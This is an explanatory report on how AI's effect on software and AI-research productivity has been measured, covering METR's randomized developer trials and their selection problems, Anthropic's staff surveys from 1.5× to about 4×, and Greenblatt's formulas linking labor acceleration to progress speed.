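The most common objection was that developers hadn't had enough practice with Cursor. Willison, a software developer and blogger, noted that 56 percent of them had never used it, and suspected that the trial mainly measured the slowdown from learning it. Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead researchers, replied that earlier studies had found gains among people with similar or less experience with their tools. More than 90 percent of the participants had already used language models, and most knew VSCode, the editor Cursor is based on. Rush added that developers who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful even if it hadn't improved their work.

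The data give this objection little support for the first 50 hours of use. People who had used Cursor before the trial had about the same slowdown as those who had not, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks hardly changed the result. A statistical adviser to METR, commenting on *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, said that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor by the end.

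There is very little evidence about developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. The paper's chart shows a gain for the one developer in this group, and Willison cites this in support of a steep learning curve. But after publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including him moves the estimate for the most experienced users from a gain of roughly 25 percent to about zero. Rush accepts that people may pick up valuable skills only after hundreds of hours, which the trial couldn't test.

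The developers' choice of tasks could have made AI look worse than it was. Ruby held back work that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more. Becker and colleagues say people who relied heavily on AI may also have been less willing to take part, although nobody raised this during recruitment. Either effect would mean that the 19 percent slowdown does not describe the developers' work as a whole, but neither would explain why AI slowed them down on the tasks they submitted.

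### Why developers misjudged their speed

The 19 percent slowdown is calculated from the developers' own notes of how long each task took. Where METR could compare these notes with screen recordings, the two closely matched, with a slowdown of 24 percent based on the notes and 25 percent based on the length of the recordings. The developers had not simply lost track of time, since they recorded longer times with AI and still concluded at the end that it had made them faster.

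To reach that conclusion, they had to judge how long their AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, and each developer completed only about 15 tasks of very different lengths, so even a careful review of their own notes might not have revealed a slowdown of this size. The interval for Ruby's individual effect, which Ruby learned later, ran from 200 percent longer to 40 percent shorter. The slowdown shows up only when the results from all 16 developers are combined, and no participant could see those results during the trial.

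Doing the tasks also barely changed developers' estimates of how much time AI saved them. They forecast a 24 percent saving before starting and estimated 20 percent at the end. The final survey asked for a single number covering all their tasks, and METR held the exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after each person's last task. Developers who couldn't work out how their tasks with and without AI had compared may have fallen back on what they had expected. The numbers fit this explanation, but METR did not test it.

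In other respects, the developers judged their work well. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, both with and without AI. They also seem to have known which tasks suited AI best, though they overestimated how much it would help on all of them. The more time they expected AI to save on a task, the less it slowed them down, and there was no slowdown on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time.

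Other explanations for the misjudgement are conjecture. One is that people confuse effort with time. A commenter on Ruby's post wondered whether developers judge their productivity by how good they feel at the end of the day. If so, a tool that makes work less tiring would seem to make it faster. This fits the developers who found working with AI less effortful, but not those who noticed no difference in effort.

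McKenzie, in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, points to flow, the state of absorption in which programmers can work for hours without noticing the time. But if flow had distorted the developers' sense of time as they worked, their notes would probably disagree with the recordings. Flow could still have affected what they remembered weeks later.

Memorable successes may also have contributed to the overestimate. Another participant likened the appeal of AI to a slot machine and asked why anyone would stop pressing a button "that has a 1% chance of fixing everything". Someone who remembers the rare prompt that solved a hard problem, and forgets the failed attempts, will overestimate how much AI helps on average. The low acceptance rate shows that many attempts failed, but METR did not measure which attempts developers remembered.

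Ruby describes a habit of opening social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, though less so during the trial. The extra idle time in the recordings suggests that other developers may have done something similar. This could help explain why AI-assisted tasks took longer. It would also explain why developers thought they had been faster, but only if people leave such pauses out when they look back.

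In McKenzie's interview, Becker calls self-reports unreliable but hesitates to call them systematically too optimistic, given the size of the trial. The freelancers who tested GitHub Copilot for Peng and colleagues underestimated their gain. It would therefore be a mistake to divide every survey answer by 1.5, or to assume that someone who reports a large gain has slowed down. METR's trial shows that skilled people who keep careful records can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all. It also shows that this can happen to a whole group at once, so averaging their answers doesn't remove the error.

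### Other developers and later tools

The slowdown itself is much harder to generalise. METR (2025) worried that readers would take it as proof that AI tools are of little use, when its own research had recently shown AI systems completing tasks that take people one to two hours. Becker and colleagues say they have no evidence of a slowdown for most software developers, and that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Code for a quick research experiment may be closer to those cases than to a ten-year-old library with strict rules for contributors. The 19 percent slowdown therefore can't serve as an estimate for staff at an AI company.

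METR suggested three ways to reconcile the slowdown with good test scores and users' enthusiastic reports. The trial may have underestimated what AI can do, the scores and reports may have overestimated it, or each may be right about a different kind of work. Some preliminary evidence supports the third explanation. When METR had agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt tasks from several of the trial's projects on their own, the agents often got the core of the code right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. An automatic test that checks only whether the code works could pass such an attempt, even though a maintainer would still have to finish the work.

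AI appeared to speed up a quarter of the 16 developers. Quentin Anthony had the best result, a 38 percent speedup according to *On METR's AI Coding RCT*. He advises starting new chats often, choosing a model to suit each job and limiting the time spent on prompting, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). These habits may have helped him, but with 16 developers doing about 15 tasks each, someone is likely to do well by chance.

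The tools have changed a lot since the trial. Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and generally worked alongside the AI instead of handing whole tasks to several agents at once. When the results came out that July, Ruby could believe that AI had slowed developers down a few months earlier, but found a slowdown much harder to believe with the newer models. In February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year before. Its second trial was meant to measure the change, but by then more developers were refusing to work without AI.

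## METR's late-2025 trial: when developers will not work without AI

METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down by 19 percent. In August 2025, METR began a second trial to see whether newer tools had changed that. By then, many open-source developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task on their own. A growing number of developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, which undermined the trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results six months later in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), with a warning that they were unreliable.

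### The raw estimates

METR had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience and worked in 143 repositories, each holding a project's code and its history. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. It paid $50 an hour, down from $150. As before, developers described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it.

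METR (2026) gives the results as negative speedups, so "a speedup of -18%" means that tasks took 18 percent less time.

| Group | Time change with AI | 95 percent interval | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

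Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with AI making no difference. The evidence that the speed factor changed between the trials is somewhat stronger. Assuming the two trials are independent, the returning developers' speed factor is about 1.45 times the one from the first trial, with an approximate interval from 1.05 to 2. But the first trial's estimate covers 16 developers, only ten of whom returned, so part of the difference could be due to which developers returned.

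The newcomers appeared to gain less from AI than the returning developers, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The first trial's results might suggest the opposite, because they linked the slowdown to large, complex projects, and some of the newcomers worked on small new ones.

Some people nevertheless reported the 18 percent as METR's new finding. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) objects that METR had not said this. METR considers the data very weak evidence for how much the gain has grown since early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the slightly stronger claim that the data are a sign that recent models speed developers up materially, but it too calls the method unreliable. METR bases its belief that developers now gain more partly on conversations with the participants.

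### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR is mainly concerned about the developers who declined to take part. An increasing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour and on tasks they chose themselves. One developer from the first trial wanted to help but added, "I really like using AI!" If the people who refuse are the ones AI helps most, the trial underestimates the average gain.

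Developers who enrolled could still keep individual tasks out of the trial. In a METR survey, 30 to 50 percent of them said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. At METR's rate of $50 an hour, doing such a task by hand would have earned $1,000 instead of $100, but the developer still didn't want to risk having to do it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

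A hypothetical example shows how much withheld tasks can change the result. A developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take 9.5 hours each and three take 2 hours each. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 72.5, a reduction of 27.5 percent and a speed factor of 1.38. If the developer withholds the three tasks that AI speeds up most, AI cuts the total for the other seven from 70 hours to 66.5, and the trial measures a reduction of only 5 percent.

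Random assignment doesn't help, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. Five percent is the correct answer for those seven tasks. Enrolling more developers who behave the same way would narrow the confidence interval around 5 percent without moving it closer to 27.5 percent.

The error is smaller if most developers submit everything. Suppose ten developers each have this list, and four withhold the three tasks. The trial then covers 88 tasks, which take 880 hours without AI and 701 with it, a cut of 20 percent. METR likewise says that selection seems to affect only a minority of its developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers are probably the most active users of AI. Staff at AI companies, who can use new models before the public, may resemble the missing developers more than those who stayed.

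METR's statistical method would make the withheld tasks matter even more. Its equation for the first trial uses the logarithm of time, so it averages proportional changes instead of adding up hours. In the example, that kind of average would show a time reduction of about 40 percent across all ten tasks, compared with 5 percent across the seven that were not withheld.

All of this assumes that developers can tell where AI helps most. Participants in the first trial could do this to some extent, though they misjudged the average effect. It is less certain that people who refuse to take part gain more from AI than those who agree, since some may refuse only because they find working with AI more pleasant.

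METR attributes the refusals and withheld tasks mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but thinks the pay cut also contributed. Lower pay compensates developers less for giving up a tool they like. Expectations and pay changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Ruby, the participant who wrote about the first trial, had also held back work, even at the higher pay rate.

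### An outside reanalysis

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), uses the trial data METR published to explore how much AI's effect varies. If the effect hardly varied, missing tasks and developers would make little difference to the overall estimate. TFD estimates that AI cut time by 6 percent across the whole sample, by 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and by 5 percent on the rest.

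The difference fits METR's suspicion that developers withheld the tasks AI would speed up most. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimenting, partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no confidence intervals, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

Developers also seemed to differ. With an average of about 14 tasks per person, individual results are too noisy to rely on alone, so TFD used a mixed-effects model, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. The average cut in this model was 7 percent, and the largest for any developer was 25 percent.

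TFD then made a rough allowance for selection, assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing and that these would resemble the best cases in the data. The calculation goes roughly like this:

- A missing task gets an extra 7 percentage points, the difference between 12 and 5.
- For the developers in the trial, the average of 6 percent on observed tasks and 13 percent on missing ones is 9.5 percent.
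- Missing developers start from 25 percent, the highest individual estimate, and the same step gives 28.5 percent.
- The average of 9.5 and 28.5 is 19 percent. TFD reports 20, presumably because of rounding.

TFD stresses that this is not a best guess at the true effect. The calculation probably assumes too many missing tasks, because METR's 30 to 50 percent is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, not the share of tasks withheld. But the missing tasks may also be unlike anything in the data. If AI shortens a task from 20 hours to 2, that is a 90 percent cut, far more than the 13 percent TFD assumes for a typical developer's missing tasks.

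### Problems with the tasks that remained

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Unfinished tasks have no completion time, so they can't be included in the comparison. For example, if two tasks were both forecast to take 10 hours but would actually take 8 and 16 without AI, a developer might give up on the longer one. The average time without AI would then appear to be 8 hours instead of 12, so AI would seem to save less time than it does. Adjusting for the forecasts doesn't fix this, because both tasks had the same forecast. If developers drop tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a change in the project's plans, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

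Differences in quality can bias the result in either direction. Developers told METR that work done with and without AI sometimes differed in code quality and in the amount of documentation or testing. If an agent writes tests that the developer would otherwise have skipped, the time with AI covers more work, and the trial understates the gain. If the developer accepts worse code because the agent produced it quickly, the trial overstates the gain, and someone may have to spend the saved time on repairs later.

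Some participants also shifted towards tasks that AI does well once they had agents. This moves the trial's figure towards uplift on new tasks and can overstate uplift in value, so it biases the figure in the opposite direction from refusals and withheld tasks.

The recorded times became less reliable when developers used several agents at once. Suppose a developer starts three agents together, each on a task that would take an hour without AI. Each agent runs for an hour and needs 20 minutes of the developer's attention, so all three tasks are finished after an hour. If the developer records an hour for each task, the speed factor is 1, and AI appears to have saved no time. Recording 20 minutes for each gives a speed factor of 3, which matches the actual output.

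Counting elapsed time therefore understates the gain, while counting only active time can overstate it if people leave out the minutes they lose switching between tasks. A developer might also work on a task from the no-AI group while waiting. The interruptions could lengthen that task, which would make AI look better by comparison.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on AI's effect for these developers, because it judged the selection effects more severe than the problems with the remaining tasks. The true effect could still be smaller, since differences in quality and task choice can raise the estimates and chance can move them either way.

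### What a new design would repair

METR's first proposal is to run shorter, more intensive experiments. Someone who won't give up AI for weeks may agree to do without it for a day or two, and researchers can more easily check that participants follow the rules and record their time properly. But large tasks don't fit into a day, and participants have little time to learn an unfamiliar tool.

A robotics company's experience illustrates how learning to use AI can affect a trial's results. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared engineers' results on set tasks with and without AI agents on two "focus days". Only one task, which involved highly repetitive code, had results at least as good with an agent on both days. By the second day, agent-assisted work had partly caught up in code quality and readability, but it still lagged in how well the code worked. The researchers consider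 the engineers' inexperience with agents a major factor and call for longer studies. A trial of only the first day would have measured mostly how beginners perform.

Higher pay could persuade more developers to take part and to submit the tasks they would rather do with AI. But it would make each trial more expensive, and it would not help researchers account for quality or time work done with parallel agents.

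Assigning tasks, as Google's trial did, would stop participants from withholding work and let researchers grade everyone by the same standard, but it would make the work less realistic. Developers in METR's trials worked on code they knew and on problems their projects needed to solve. An assigned task short enough for a trial usually has to leave out much of that background.

METR recognises that if it randomly assigned developers instead of tasks, developers would withhold fewer tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part and the result would be less precise. Developers assigned to work without AI might also quit when they found out, and the two groups would then no longer be similar.

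Other proposals give up the randomized comparison, so they don't require anyone to work without AI. METR plans to observe how its open-source developers use agents, improve its survey questions and test what agents can do alone. It also points to data from GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, where Claude Code already writes about 4 percent of commits.

The blogger who objected to the 18 percent claim doubts that a controlled trial is still practical when everyone uses AI. The blogger also points out that even a successful trial would cover only independent contributors doing separate tasks. In a company, faster coding might not get more software into use if colleagues can't review and test it quickly enough.

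### Comparisons from later in 2026

One way to avoid refusals is to let everyone use AI and randomly assign the model. METR tried this in a pilot, described in Bravansky and Mahamud's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, so the task is much closer to AI research than most of the work in METR's earlier trials.

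People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The speed factor is

8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8.

This figure describes the gain from replacing one model with another, and the gain over working without AI could be much larger. If, hypothetically, Opus 4.6 had made the same people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 would have made them 2.7 times as fast (1.5 × 1.8). Measuring the actual speedup from Opus 4.6 would require a group without AI, which would bring back the problem of developers refusing to work that way.

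METR counted active human time, so time when an agent ran unattended did not count against participants. That avoids one of the timing problems in the late-2025 trial, but a whole research project might speed up by a factor of less than 1.8, since people may still have to wait for agents and training runs. The ratio could also differ at another level of performance, because the last improvements to a script may be much harder to find than the first. And the task came with a clear goal, whereas researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on.

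Some researchers still ask people to work without AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a study in which people tried to reproduce the results of published papers, some of them on machine learning. They worked either with the agent Codex CLI, running GPT-5.4, or without any generative AI. Those working without it had to add a term to every Google query to suppress the AI-written summaries.

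Outside events sometimes take a tool away from people who would never have volunteered to give it up. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks many developers who had used it in Claude Code had to use an older model, mostly Opus 4.8. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, Yining Hua of Harvard found that these developers merged work at nearly the same rate as before. Five model upgrades during 2026 also brought no reliable increase in merged work, but starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect.

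Nobody could refuse to take part in this comparison, but it wasn't a randomized trial. Other changes during those weeks may have affected the result, and developers may have worked longer hours to make up for the weaker model. The finding doesn't contradict METR's pilot, which compared Fable 5 with an older Opus model. The pilot measured progress on one task, and developers can finish a task sooner without merging more work.

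METR used other kinds of evidence for its 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining employee surveys and data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, but this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR had no comparison group working without AI, so it had to infer how much of the acceleration came from AI assistance, and tentatively put the share at about 80 percent.

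## Anthropic's staff surveys, from a 50 percent gain to fourfold output

Between August 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic repeatedly asked its staff how much more they got done with Claude. The average answer in the first survey was a 50 percent gain in productivity, and the median answer in the last was about four times as much output. The surveys didn't require anyone to work without AI, so they could include the kind of people who refused to join METR's second trial. But respondents had to imagine what they would have produced without AI.

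Anthropic gives some results as percentage gains and others as multiples. A gain of 50 percent means 1.5 times the output, and a gain of 100 percent means twice the output.

### The August 2025 study

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the first survey. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the most capable models available at the time.

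On average, respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work and were 50 percent more productive because of it. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28 and 20 percent. Both sets of figures come from the same questionnaire, so the apparent growth depends on how well respondents remembered their work from a year before. Fourteen percent of respondents reported a current productivity gain of more than 100 percent.

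The researchers got 68 of the responses by posting the survey in internal Slack channels. For the other 64, they picked 20 teams and messaged 207 people, about a third of whom answered. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. The company also knew who gave each answer, and employees may have been reluctant to criticise its main product.

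Anthropic considers the 50 percent gain roughly consistent with a 67 percent rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code. The comparison is loose, because engineers could already get code from Claude in a chat window before then. The rise reflects the switch to a better tool and anything else that changed over the same period, whereas survey respondents were estimating the gain from using Claude at all.

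The survey also asked how Claude had changed the time people spent on each kind of task and the amount they produced. In almost every category, people reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. The two answers combine as

productivity factor = output factor / time factor.

For example, someone who spends 10 percent less time on debugging but fixes 35 percent more bugs is 1.5 times as productive (1.35/0.9). Although respondents saved time on average, some spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude. Some had to clean up its code, while others kept going with work they would previously have abandoned.

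Respondents estimated that they would not have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. This included interactive dashboards, extra documentation and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. Since Claude assisted with 59 percent of their work, such tasks made up about 16 percent of everything they did. If these shares refer to output, and a person produces 100 units without Claude and 150 with it, then 24 of the 150 units come from extra tasks, and their output on work they would have done anyway rises only to 126. The extra tasks are probably worth less to the company than the same amount of ordinary work, so the gain in value could be well below 50 percent. Some respondents may already have allowed for this in their answers.

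The transcripts show that staff were delegating more. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions per transcript that Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Average task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and the share of transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14 to 37 percent.

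Anthropic thinks this shift plausibly explains the productivity gains, but people can delegate more without finishing sooner. The shares also can't show whether staff built more features in total, because Anthropic's sampling method captures only the mix of tasks.

Some of the logged work was clearly AI research. The team that runs the first and largest stage of Claude's training used Claude Code mainly to build new features, and much of this work was running extra experiments. Such experiments need computing power as well as staff time, which matters for the later dispute over how much productivity gains speed up progress.

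In interviews, staff described giving Claude tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check, and keeping most design decisions for themselves. Anthropic suggests that choosing tasks this way may explain why its staff gained from AI while the developers in METR's early-2025 trial slowed down. But METR's developers could also choose when to use AI, and they still misjudged whether it was helping.

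### Two small surveys before model releases

The next two surveys appeared in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that Anthropic publishes with new models. Anthropic's safety rules at the time called for extra precautions once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Claude had begun to pass most of the automated tests that were supposed to rule this out, so the company surveyed its staff.

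Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November, reports a survey of 18 technical staff, most of them from the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own AI research and engineering, took notes, and then estimated how much more productive it made them. The median estimate was a gain of 100 percent, and the mean was a gain of 220 percent, or 3.2 times the output.

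A few very large answers made the mean so much higher. Half of the participants reported gains below 100 percent, so the other half must have averaged more than 300 percent to produce a mean of 220. The participants had similar habits and used the same model, and a survey of 18 people can't show whether their gains really differed so much or whether they defined a productivity gain differently.

The choice of statistic also mattered for the safety decision. To rule out the threshold, Anthropic had required that fewer than half of the participants think the model could fully replace a junior researcher and that the median productivity boost be below 3×. No participant thought it could, and the median was 2×. If Anthropic had used the mean, which was 3.2×, the second condition would not have been met.

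Most participants would rather have lost access to Opus 4.5 than to Claude Code. Much of the gain they reported therefore came from Claude Code, which they could also use with older models.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported estimates from 16 technical staff. This time Anthropic recruited from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because it thought the heaviest users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. But it also recognised that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do.

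The estimates ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a mean of 152 and a median of 100. Anthropic calls them more modest than those from earlier surveys of heavy users. That is true of the mean, but the median was the same as for Opus 4.5. Because there were only 16 answers, leaving out a single answer of 700 percent would lower the mean to about 115.

Answers to another question in the same survey show how easily respondents can misunderstand what they are asked. Two of the 16 thought that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher in their field, and three thought it probably could after three months of work on its tools and instructions. Some of these five had given other answers that didn't fit this view, such as a very low estimate of their own productivity gain. When Anthropic contacted all five, each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more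 pessimistic on reflection. The company then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher.

The follow-up probably made the result more accurate, but Anthropic describes contacting only those who had given the more optimistic answers. Some of the other 11 might also have changed their minds. The card also doesn't mention any such conversations about the productivity estimates, which are at least as open to misunderstanding.

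### Fourfold output with Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that it did not release to the general public. The company had asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×. The card does not give the number of respondents or the exact question.

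*When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without access to any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The system card's figure may come from the same survey, but it is a geometric mean rather than a median.

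This wording is better than a general question about productivity because Anthropic asked only about projects that people would have done anyway. That excludes the most obvious Cadillac tasks, so the answers should be closer to uplift on old tasks. But AI can also add work within a project. A researcher who now makes ten charts where two would have been enough may count all ten as output.

If coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, as Kwa assumes, even instant coding would only double their output. For output to quadruple, AI would also have to halve the time they spend on everything else, including meetings, reading, waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. That may be possible for some researchers, but it is a much stronger claim than a fourfold gain in coding speed. Respondents who thought mainly about the parts of a project where they used Claude would have overestimated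 the gain for the whole project.

Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than 4×. It still finds the overall claim plausible and concludes that a significant share of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. It cites an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer as support, though it thinks that number overstates the productivity gain.

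For a separate survey in its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic didn't talk the question through with respondents this time, but suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6.

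The card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, also included a staff survey, but according to Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, it was about Mythos Preview. Most respondents did not expect Mythos Preview to fully replace an entry-level researcher, and they gave it close to even odds on ambiguous week-long tasks. The survey therefore can't show whether Opus 4.7 helped staff more or less than earlier models.

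The fourfold figure also predates several models. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which it judged to be "well below the capability level of our human engineers" at automated AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September. A model well below an engineer's level can still make engineers much more productive, so we can't tell from the June judgement whether the gain had grown since March.

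### Why the answers do not form a trend

| Survey | Model | Respondents | How Anthropic chose them | Output compared with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | 132 | Slack posts and messages to 20 teams | Average 1.5× |
| November 2025 card | Opus 4.5 | 18 | Mostly the heaviest Claude Code users | Median 2×, mean 3.2× |
| February 2026 card | Opus 4.6 | 16 | Wider mix, including infrastructure staff | Median 2×, mean 2.5× |
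| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130 | Research teams | Median about 4× |
| April 2026 card | Mythos Preview | Not given | Technical staff | Geometric mean about 4× |

The table's figures of 2.5× for February and 4× for March can't be compared directly to measure a change in the gain, because 2.5× is an ordinary mean and 4× is a median or a geometric mean. A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, and very large answers affect it less than they affect an ordinary mean. If five people answer 1.5, 2, 2, 3 and 8, the median is 2, the geometric mean is 2.7 and the ordinary mean is 3.3.

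The median gain stayed at 2× from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, then doubled with Mythos Preview. The ordinary mean fell from 3.2× with Opus 4.5 to 2.5× with the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it fell because the company had stopped focusing on heavy users. The March poll drew on a different group again, all from research teams. If researchers gain more from AI than infrastructure staff, the change in who answered would raise the median even if the model were no better.

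The two surveys may also have used different baselines. The March question specified a comparison with no access to any AI model, but the February card mentions only gains "from the use of Claude Opus 4.6". If Opus 4.5 raises a person's output to 2 times the level without AI and Opus 4.6 raises it to 2.4 times that level, the person could truthfully report a gain of 140 percent over having no AI or 20 percent over the previous model. Any respondents who made the second comparison would have lowered the February results.

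Some of the increase in March is probably real. Mythos Preview scored above the trend of earlier Claude models on Anthropic's index of capability tests, and nobody in the February survey thought Opus 4.6 had been a bigger improvement than Opus 4.5. But the surveys can't separate the effect of a better model from the effects of changing the question and the respondents. Anthropic could have separated them by asking the same staff the same question about both models.

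### Anthropic's case that progress had not doubled

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, its safety rules included a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic argued that the model was below this threshold despite the fourfold gain in output, partly because AI assistance doesn't give researchers more computing power for experiments.

The calculation depends on an elasticity, which measures how strongly progress responds to a change in researchers' output. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1 percent increase in output speeds up progress by about 0.5 percent. Anthropic combined its own estimate of the elasticity with the survey result and found a progress multiplier below 2. It estimated that reaching 2 in this way would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one observed, or roughly 40×. The card doesn't give the elasticity or the formula.

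Anthropic had other evidence that AI had not caused a doubling. It interviewed the people behind the research advances that improved Mythos Preview, and concluded that the models available at the time had not helped much. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only positive claims, so it might have missed contributions that staff underrated. Still, its findings are a reason to distrust first impressions of a new model, and it polled staff soon after they gained access to Mythos Preview.

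### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised both the 4× figure and the conclusion Anthropic drew from it. His first complaint is that Anthropic didn't define productivity uplift. The company wrote that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched internal experience, which leaves unclear whether Anthropic believed its staff were four times as productive.

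Greenblatt says the most straightforward interpretation is a serial labor acceleration of 4, meaning that AI helps as much as if all technical staff worked four times as fast without it. He considers this very unlikely. He guesses, with low confidence, that the figure is about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

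Greenblatt's guess is not a measurement either, and he had no access to Anthropic's data. But the gap between 1.55 and 4 is large. If he came to believe the higher figure, he would expect AI to be able to take over coding at AI companies in about 1.3 years instead of four, mostly because he would conclude that today's models are closer to that point than he had thought.

To convert a labor gain into faster progress, Greenblatt begins with a formula for research progress:

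speed of research progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45.

Here L is the serial labor acceleration, and C is the factor by which computing power for experiments increases. The exponents add up to 1, so if staff worked twice as fast and had twice as much computing power, research would progress twice as fast. AI assistance raises L but leaves C at 1. A fourfold labor acceleration therefore speeds up research by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.14.

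This covers only progress from better algorithms and other research. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the remaining third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up. This gives

progress multiplier = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3.

For L = 4, the result is 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.76, which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75. So even if the survey figure were a true labor acceleration, Anthropic would be right that the speedup in progress falls short of a doubling, but only just. For Greenblatt's own guess of L = 1.55, the result is about 1.18.

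To find the acceleration L needed for a doubling, we set the multiplier to 2. The research part must then contribute 5/3, so L^0.55 must be 2.5, and L is 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. That is about a third more than the survey's 4×, whereas Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the survey's figure. Greenblatt adds that, as he understands it, a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about 8.

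The result depends heavily on the exponent for labor. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, with the exponents for labor and computing power adding up to 1.

| Exponent for labor | Progress multiplier if L = 4 | L needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

At the top of this range, a true fourfold acceleration would already have crossed Anthropic's threshold. At the bottom, a doubling would require a 21-fold acceleration, only about half the 40-fold acceleration that Anthropic's estimate implies. Greenblatt's formula gives 40 only if the exponent for labor is about 0.25.

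A different kind of formula could also produce Anthropic's number. In Greenblatt's version, faster staff always speed up research, however little computing power they have. Economists also use formulas in which the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. One example with the same weights is

speed of research progress = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45/C).

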